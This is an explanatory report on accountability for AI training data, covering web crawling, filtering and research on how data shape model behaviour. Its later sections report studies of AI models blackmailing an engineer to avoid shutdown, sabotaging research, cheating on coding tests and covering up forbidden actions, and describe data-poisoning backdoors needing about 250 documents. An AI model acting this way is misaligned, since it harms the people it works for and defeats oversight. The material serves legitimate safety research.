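# Accountability for Training Data in AI Development: Provenance, Quality and Governance

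## What is a training dataset, and who makes the decisions about it?

A training dataset is the text, images, code or other records that a machine-learning model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of the data comes from the public web. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) assembles the dataset, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to fit it, so programmers do not write the model's knowledge or habits by hand.

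Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the "loss", equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The loss depends only on what the text contains, so the model learns false sentences as effectively as true ones, and a sentence that appears in a thousand documents affects the parameters a thousand times.

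Training runs in stages that use different material. Pretraining is the first and largest. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens for one mid-sized model. Midtraining comes at the end of pretraining and still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller, selected set of text, typically heavy in mathematics, code and reference material. At this point the model can only continue text, and post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Post-training data include example answers written by people or other models, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass its tests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often by someone other than its maker. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters.

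### One web page, from publisher to model

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a flooded housing estate on its website. Whether the article ends up in a model's training data, and in what form, depends on a series of decisions, nearly all made by people who will never read it.

The newspaper makes the first decision, which is whether to let crawlers copy its pages. Crawlers are programs that visit and copy web pages automatically, and a site can post instructions for them in a small text file called robots.txt. Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit, has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Two lines in robots.txt turn away its crawler, CCBot, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes Common Crawl's archive as the one resource that remains central to most AI training. Common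 Crawl also stores the robots.txt files it finds, so a record of the newspaper's choice survives.

Copies from earlier visits are harder to remove. Common Crawl publishes a registry of site owners who have asked to opt out and has said it will honour legitimate requests. In June 2026, the US trade body Digital Content Next nonetheless sent it a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting members' protected articles and remove those it already held. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the trade body also questioned whether Common Crawl removes articles when publishers ask.

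If the newspaper lets the crawler in, Common Crawl decides whether to fetch the article. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how that works. Since 2017 the crawler has relied on a measure called harmonic centrality, which ranks a web domain by how easily one can reach it through links from other domains:

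H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other domain *y*, and *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from *y* to *x*. A newspaper with direct links from 200 domains and two-step paths from another 3,000 scores 200 + 3,000/2 = 1,700 from those alone. Every page on a domain gets the domain's score. The software then raises the priority of pages that are new or not recently visited, and a monthly quota determines how far down the ranking it crawls. The director defended a quota of about three billion pages, arguing that a crawl ten times larger would include more low-ranked pages and more junk.

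The result is a small, skewed sample of the web. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, fewer than one in 450 of the more than one trillion pages on the organisation's list of candidates for crawling. Most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Common Crawl's staff reject the popular description of the archive as a copy of the internet.

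For each page it fetches, Common Crawl keeps the raw HTML, a plain-text version and an index entry with the address, and it cuts off anything beyond 5 MiB. Apart from fighting spam, it does not judge the content. The director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech needs the hate speech left in, and that anyone who wants to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Whoever downloads the archive therefore becomes responsible for its content. The record of rights also becomes less complete at that point. *CORTEX* (2026) presents a dataset built from the archive and lists Common Crawl's liberal terms of use as its data licence. Those terms govern access to the archive, not the newspaper's copyright in its flood article.

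From here on, the developer, or a research group building a dataset for developers, makes the decisions. The first is which program to use to extract the text from the page and remove menus and advertisements. *AICC* (2025) tested the effect of this choice by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on text from different extractors, with identical filtering afterwards. Finer extraction produced better models. Extraction can also lose details such as the publication date, which the *CORTEX* pipeline's first extractor, a common one, does not reliably recover, so the pipeline runs a second.

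The next step is deduplication. Software computes a fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint, because repeated text wastes computation and yields less with each repetition. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, this step alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Someone has to choose which copy to keep. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, the developers kept the copy with the most recent crawl date. Under that rule, if another site reprinted the flood article and the crawler visited that site later, the dataset would keep the reprinting site's address.

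Developers exercise their most visible judgement in filtering. They use rules to remove pages with too much internal repetition or with spam phrases, and blocklists to remove whole sites. They also use classifiers, which are smaller models that score documents. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* team used one to catch content its own policy prohibits and two more to score quality. The grounds for such choices can be weak. According to Baack, the research group EleutherAI built the widely reused dataset Pile-CC by training a classifier to prefer text resembling pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. It then set the threshold to give the amount of data it needed. This filter would have kept or removed the flood article depending on how closely it resembled those pages. Critics could object to the method because EleutherAI had published it.

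In the last step, developers combine web text with collections they consider better, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books, and set each source's share of the mixture. The *Olmo 3* team sorted its web text by topic and quality so that it could repeat the preferred parts during training, so some articles may be used several times and others not at all. Convention also influences the mixture. BigScience, a research collaboration that set out to build a more carefully curated corpus, still included filtered Common Crawl data because leaving them out would have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones.

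The finished model is a file of parameters and does not include a list of the documents used to train it. The developer holds whatever lists and logs exist.

### The people in the supply chain

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) maps the actors along this chain and is the source of most of the examples below. It covers more than the flood article's path because post-training and fine-tuning involve people who never work with a web crawl.

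| Actor | Examples | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data producers | Journalists, social media users, researchers, businesses | What to publish, and whether to admit crawlers |
| Aggregators | Common Crawl; Google, Meta and Microsoft | Which material to copy and keep |
| Labelling workers and vendors | Scale AI, Surge AI, Appen and the people they engage | Which label is right or which answer is better, within the client's instructions |
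| Developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, university laboratories | Sources, filters and mixture, and the instructions to labellers |
| Fine-tuners | Firms, public bodies and hobbyists adapting an existing model | Which further examples to train on |
| Deployers | Hospitals, banks, employers | Which model to use, for what task and on whom |

One company can fill several rows. Google, for example, collects web data, processes them and trains models on them, so no outside party sees the handovers. Data can also pass through a reseller. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newspapers sued Brave, a browser and search company, in November 2026, alleging that it sells scraped articles to AI firms and bypasses paywalls. A developer who buys from such a reseller relies on its account of where the text came from.

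### Provenance, lineage, quality and accountability

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made them and what rights govern their use. For the flood article, that means the newspaper, the reporter, the date and the copyright. Lineage is the record of what happened after collection, such as which extractor ran, which duplicate was kept and which classifier accepted the text. Some researchers use "provenance" for both, but a developer can log every operation since the download and still not know who owns the text. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that this problem is especially acute in "datasets of datasets", where compilers bundle hundreds of collections and lose the original records because no standard structure exists to carry them.

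Data quality is fitness for a stated use, a definition that database researchers settled on in the 1990s. The flood article may be excellent for teaching a model English prose but poor for teaching it how insurers assess flood damage. Nobody can judge the article's quality without specifying a use, so the judgment depends partly on who chooses that use.

Accountability is a three-part relation between people: someone must explain and justify a decision, someone else has the standing to question and judge the explanation, and a consequence follows if the explanation is bad or never comes. An engineer who has to defend a filter to her manager is accountable to the manager, but not to outsiders such as a newspaper. Publishing a description of a dataset provides only the first part if no one has the power to challenge the description.

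### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of how decisions about data go wrong. The researchers, all at Google Research, interviewed 53 AI practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda or Ghana. The practitioners built systems for uses where errors hurt people or other living things, such as cancer diagnosis, loan decisions and the detection of poaching. The researchers called chains of events in which an early problem with data compounds into later damage "data cascades". They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

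The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, arose when a system trained on clean data was used in the physical world. For example, models for detecting eye disease were trained on spotless images and failed in the clinic when there were specks of dust on the images. These cascades could take two or three years to surface. Another 43.4% described cascades caused by a lack of expertise in the field of application. Wildlife patrollers disputed one Indian team's predictions of where poachers would strike, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Conflicting incentives between developers and the partners who collected data were reported by 32.1%, and poor documentation across organisations by 20.8%. The researchers thought all of these problems stemmed from a field that rewarded work on models with publications and jobs and treated work on data as a chore.

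The 92% is the share of people who described a cascade when interviewed about data problems, so it is weak evidence of the share of projects that fail. The researchers found participants partly through referrals and, because of the pandemic, could not watch them at work. The cases are convincing evidence that cascades happen and of how they unfold, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur.

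More recently, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found that data defects also spread in mature organisations that took data seriously. It draws on interviews conducted between April and June 2026 with 16 practitioners in nine organisations. Nine of the practitioners worked in automotive and other safety-critical fields. Separate teams were responsible for the data sources, the models and the checks, but no role was responsible for the whole chain, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Once a model had learned from the faulty data, engineers could trace the fault only through costly experiments.

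Some of the checks were circular as well. One engineer, unable to inspect every label by hand, ran the trained model over its own training data and treated an unusually high loss as a sign of a wrong label. This method finds many errors, but it misses those the model has learned from the labels. Another participant said that the worst car crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a file of 10,000 crashes can lack most of the fatal ones, and inspecting the dataset would not reveal the gap. If Gopinath and colleagues are right, giving data work more prestige would solve only part of the problem, and someone would also have to be responsible for the whole chain. Their sample is small, though, and neither study looked closely at the companies that train the largest models.

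### The argument for accountability

The case for making people answer for training data has five steps, and each can fail separately.

1. *Choices about training data shape how a model behaves and what risks it poses.* Experiments can test this. If models came out much the same whatever went into them, copyright and privacy would be the main reasons left for caring.
2. *Identifiable people make those choices.* Each step in the flood article's journey had an author, down to the person who set the Reddit threshold. The interviews of 2026 put pressure on this premise all the same, because a harmful result may come from several reasonable decisions and belong to no one in particular.
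3. *Outsiders cannot see the choices.* This is untrue of open projects such as *Olmo 3*. It is largely true of the leading companies: Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that nobody outside knows how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pick their pages, and that official disclosures list what a dataset contains without the reasons for including it.
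4. *People who make hidden choices that put others at risk owe those others an account.* This premise is moral, and no experiment on models can supply it. A developer may accept it in general and still hold that trade secrets, or the sheer cost of keeping records for billions of documents, outweigh it in a given case.
5. *Therefore the people who choose training data should have to account for their choices*, to someone with the standing to question them and the power to attach a consequence.

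## Does the choice of data change a model's values and behaviour?

Training data determine much of a model's knowledge. For example, a model trained on no Finnish cannot write Finnish. The case for accountability depends on a stronger claim, that data also affect what a model does when it could act in more than one way, such as correcting a user or flattering them. In this context, a model's "values" are stable patterns in such choices, whether or not the model has an inner life.

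Researchers can test whether the choice of data changes a model's values and behaviour by training models that differ only in their data and comparing how they behave. This is expensive at the pretraining stage, and alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers and users intend, has concentrated on post-training. Much of this research has assumed that pretraining gives a model knowledge and skill but leaves its behaviour roughly neutral.

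### What a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Alignment Pretraining*. The web contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to technical papers, about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. When a developer later instructs a model to act as an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do, based partly on this writing. Researchers fear that the model will then behave like the AI systems described there, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers and users intend, such as deception or resistance to correction.

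The group compared models of 6.9 billion parameters, each the product of 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, to make the models familiar with the format of the test. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text minus whatever a blocklist caught, namely passages about AI and hostile references to intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and the group filled the gap by repeating some of the rest.
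- The misaligned-documents model read the baseline text plus synthetic documents, meaning documents that other models had generated, in which an AI takes a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
- The aligned-documents model read the baseline text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents in which an AI takes the aligned action.

For the test, the group had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions based on published material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developer's specification or secretly loyal to the model's own aims. The synthetic documents depict situations like those in 2,671 questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The group generated no documents for the other 1,503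 questions, which came from textbook material, so it could use these to check whether an effect extends to situations that no document was meant to cover. The group put each question in eight formats, covering both orders of the two options, and averaged the results.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last column, the model was also told it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

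| Model | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training | Matched questions, after post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
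| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |

Aligned documents had by far the largest effect, though filtering also helped. Before post-training, the documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones. The held-out result is more impressive because the matched documents nearly give away the answers.

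The evidence that grim writing about AI makes models worse is more mixed. Misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and left it at 40% on the held-out ones. Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so those figures alone are weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when the documents were added late. With misaligned documents in midtraining only, the rate rose to 67% on the matched questions and 60% on the held-out ones. When the group trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from misaligned documents, the rate reached 74%.

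Every model then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences between the models shrank but did not disappear. The filtered model's lead over the baseline fell from 14 points to 4. The aligned-documents model, at 13%, was still far below the baseline's 35%.

One result suggests that a model's behaviour can be hard to judge from its data alone. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout was the worst of the four main versions before post-training, but afterwards it made misaligned choices 27% of the time, less often than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, as earlier research on toxic text had proposed. This could explain why adding such documents only in midtraining did lasting damage, with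 a rate after post-training of 45%, ten points above the baseline. The explanation is still a guess, though. The model's misalignment had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed, and the group could not say why. They could afford only one training run per version, at about $35,000 each, so chance may have affected the results.

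The group also concludes that using aligned documents only in midtraining gives most of the benefit. With the helpful-and-harmless instruction, this produced about four fifths of the improvement from a full course of documents, but only about half without the instruction. The version with aligned documents in an extra billion tokens at the end did better, at 15% without the instruction. Half a billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the total, were enough to achieve this. Average scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell modestly, from 49% for the baseline to 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with late ones, although the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%.

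These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a task with access to someone's email. The baseline was also weak. The group ran its questions on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a more capable model trained without the special documents, and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned option 15% of the time, so ordinary training can evidently reach similar scores. How closely the documents resemble the test may also matter a great deal, because fiction about kindly AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, had much less effect.

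### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a retest on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released, trained a second on as many tokens of the misaligned documents, and gave a third neither. All three then went through post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the comparison.

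On the original two-option questions, the versions came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the small models, and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often. On five of seven conversational tests, the aligned-documents and misaligned-documents versions scored about the same. The aligned-documents version did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the misaligned-documents version did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. In tests where the model had to carry out a task, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly.

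The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suggest that documents about AI misconduct, however the story ends, make the subject more salient to the model and so help it learn better habits later. They also allow that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or midtraining too late, though that amount is not far short of the half-billion tokens that had a large effect on the small models. The two experiments gave similar results on questions that resemble the documents. For realistic work, the OpenAI result is more relevant, and there the content of the documents made no consistent difference.

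### Narrow fine-tuning, broad misalignment

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, and it has produced stranger results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that started this line of research. Betley and colleagues took a model that had ordinary safety training and fine-tuned it on computer code containing security flaws. The model went on to endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny, none of which had any connection to the code. Later experiments produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in several families of models and with other narrow datasets, including bad medical and financial advice. Someone reviewing the code before training would have had good reason to expect the model to write insecure programs, but no reason to expect it to endorse misogyny.

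Models generated most of the bad examples in such experiments, and these examples might carry something harmful besides their visible content. To avoid this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built two fine-tuning sets from chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. One set used the most upvoted answer to each question and the other the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Part of the effect may therefore have little to do with bad content. Any fine-tuning on unfamiliar material can overwrite earlier safety training, a process researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the model may then drift back towards behaviour it learned in pretraining.

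If that is what happens, a model's state before fine-tuning should help to predict where it will misbehave afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that it does, to a limited extent. They compared the scores of fine-tuned models with those of the corresponding pretrained models, question by question. On their two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Activations, the internal numbers a model computes while reading a question, were better predictors. Those recorded before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards, but this method requires access to the model's internals.

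Askin and colleagues tested which features of the data determine how misalignment spreads. They built twelve datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts, with a good and a harmful answer to each. They fine-tuned models on the harmful answers from one dataset at a time and tested them on all twelve. They counted a response as emergent misalignment if another model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Misalignment spread more between datasets with the same task than between datasets with the same topic. A model that has learned to give harmful medical tutoring is therefore likely to give harmful financial tutoring too, but less likely to give harmful critiques of medical texts.

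The group also studied the effect of the pretraining mix by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Every task in this language had two valid kinds of answer, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one kind aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained the model on both, trained it to give the aligned kind, then fine-tuned it on the misaligned kind for a single task and topic. The misaligned answers spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. For a hard task, they also spread more widely when a larger share of the pretraining examples had been misaligned. An artificial language has no harmful meanings, so the experiment can only show how a pattern of answers spreads, but it suggests that a developer's pretraining choices can affect how much damage someone else's careless fine-tuning does later.

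Fine-tuning the misaligned models on good answers from almost any one of the twelve datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever dataset had caused it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. A reader can see that something is wrong with the data in emergent misalignment, but not in subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out the procedure. A researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then gives it an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers that begins 845, 778, 982. The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and answering with cat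 puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Preferences about animals are harmless, but models can pass on worse traits in the same way. Askin and colleagues report that students trained on numbers, code or worked reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned themselves, even after filters had removed anything related to the trait. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have continued the text differently. At those points the teacher's choice of a number reflects its trait, and the student learns to imitate that choice, although a human reader sees only numbers.

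Askin and colleagues also separated the influence of the teacher from that of the text. In one set-up, the student wrote every response itself and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student trained on text the teacher had written. Changing the text while keeping the same teacher changed how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher still determined which tasks and topics were most affected. Developers routinely train new models on the output of older ones, so the choice of teacher can matter as much as the content of the data.

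Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The experiments by Askin and colleagues cannot settle the matter because they also used LoRA, and the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cannot settle it because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the effect depends on LoRA, it would matter less for developers who train all of a model's parameters and more for the many smaller organisations that use LoRA.

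### Teaching values on purpose

Developers also choose data to give a model particular values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried this with compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training barely covers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents present attention to welfare as something that competent institutions take for granted and that leads to better results, without ever instructing the reader to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on a similar number of questions and answers in which an assistant gives compassionate replies. They then used another model to score both versions on 26 open questions about the treatment of animals.

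The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens to learn from. A separate check supports the view that the content mattered. Models trained on animal-welfare documents also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mention, than models trained on similar documents about urban density.

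The lead disappeared with further training on ordinary, unrelated instructions. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and both were 52% after 5,000. Tice and colleagues had found that their documents still had an effect after more than two million such examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the conflict, since they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues added them before that stage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that the choice of model used to write the documents affected the results. With identical templates, documents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 47%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Some of these comparisons rest on a single training run each, so the gaps may be partly noise.

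*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account from a leading developer of how training data affects a model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic found that its own models and those of other companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers now think the main cause was a gap in the data. Nearly all the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were conversations without tool use. When a scenario included tools, the models seem to have fallen back on what pretraining text suggests an AI in a dramatic story would do. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

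To fix the problem, the researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a temptation much like those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to weigh the ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of transcripts, but tended to explain its reasons in the new one. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of such data, to 85 million tokens, reduced the rate to about 1%.

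A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, a model compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit better. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, nearly as bad as with no treatment. In further experiments, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

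Fiction helped here but did little in Tice and colleagues' small models. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the stories, many of which explain a character's reasons at length. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what makes such stories work, and they warn that other companies may not get the same results. All these figures come from Anthropic researchers testing Anthropic's models, mostly on Anthropic's own tests.

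The researchers reported that their first remedy, training on scenarios that resemble a test, improved the score on that test but did not reduce misconduct on a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never committed blackmail in the test. However, it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, whose team studies the computations inside Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.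 The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the datasets that worked best after many attempts, and several of their failures fit Lindsey's description. Lindsey's account is probably the better starting point for forecasting the effect of a new dataset, since it describes what usually happens.

### Accountability when reading the data is not enough

This evidence supports a weaker form of the argument's first step. Choices about data do change how models behave, sometimes greatly and with very little text, but the direction and reach of the change are hard to predict, even for the people who run the experiments. An inspector with a complete copy of a training corpus could check it for copyrighted material or personal information. But if she had used it to predict the model's behaviour, she would have ranked two of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* in the wrong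 order and approved the number sequences without further checks.

A useful account of training data would therefore have to include facts that do not appear in the text. It would identify the model that generated any synthetic data, since both the teacher experiments and the animal-welfare documents suggest that this matters. It would also state when the data entered training, because the same sort of misaligned documents did lasting harm late in training and apparently none early on. Above all, an outsider would need to know how closely the training data resembled the tests that a developer cites as proof of good behaviour. A near-zero blackmail rate is much weaker evidence if the model was trained on thousands of blackmail scenarios than if it had never seen one.

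Unpredictability also affects how much blame is fair. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters containing bad advice could hardly foresee that the model would become hostile in other conversations, and the developer's pretraining mix may have made the bad behaviour spread further. Neither chose this result, but both could have tested for it, and the problem is easy to fix once someone notices it. It seems more reasonable to hold people responsible for testing a model after they change its data than for failing to predict the result.

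The OpenAI retest gives some support to the view that regulators should test finished models and leave the data alone, since documents with opposite messages led to much the same conduct on realistic tasks. But tests cover a limited range of situations, and when a model fails outside that range, someone has to find out why. The Anthropic researchers could trace the blackmail problem to missing tool-use examples because they knew what the safety data contained and could retrain models with different data. Outsiders have neither that knowledge nor the ability to retrain the models. Records of training data may therefore be more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

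Disclosure also matters when a developer has deliberately tried to instil a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who favour the technique, point out that it works for undesirable values as well, and they call for audits of pretraining data and norms for disclosing such interventions. A reader who found one of their own documents in a corpus of billions would take it for an ordinary institutional report and, without disclosure, would have no way of knowing that someone had put it there to change the model's values.

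## What harm can bad data do, and does filtering prevent it?

Some training data contains material that nobody argues should be there, such as illegal images or documents that someone planted to sabotage a model. Developers mostly try to filter it out, and how well this works depends on the problem. Researchers have studied five problems in some depth: illegal content, deliberate poisoning, leaked test questions, recycled model output and dangerous technical knowledge.

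### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion image addresses with captions, which the nonprofit LAION compiled from Common Crawl's archive. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used it as training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that the list included the addresses of hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

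According to Fortune (2023), the investigation started when another researcher saw keywords that suggested a public dataset might contain such material and alerted David Thiel, who later wrote the Stanford report. Thiel's team first narrowed the list using LAION's own classifier scores for sexual content (Notebookcheck). They then relied mainly on tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with databases of fingerprints from known abuse images. This let them search without looking at the images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where it could.

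The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The suspected images amount to about one per 1.8 million entries. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints only match images that someone has already reported, and the team may have missed images that LAION's classifier had scored as harmless.

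LAION had said it used "rigorous filters to detect and remove illegal content". It withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M, and the next year put LAION-5B back online with thousands of links removed, as reported in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse*. The cleaned version does not affect copies of the old one that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on it. It is unclear how much a few thousand images influence a model trained on billions, but copying and circulating such images harms the children in them regardless.

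LAION could have found many of these images before publishing the list, since the fingerprint databases already existed. The Stanford team recommends checking all future image datasets against such databases. Thiel had the impression that the dataset's makers were AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures. Outsiders found the problem only because LAION had published its list, and they could not have run the same search on a company's private dataset.

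### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a corpus so that models trained on it behave as the attacker wants. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

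Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned documents in a training corpus hardly affects whether an attack succeeds. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to create a backdoor, which was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

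The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a share of

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or one token in about 620,000. For the smallest models the share was 0.0035%. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the larger corpus, that would have meant about 155,000 documents. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If 250 documents were also enough for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, the size of the one used for JoyAI-LLM Flash, the share would be one token in 49 million, but the experiments did not go that far.

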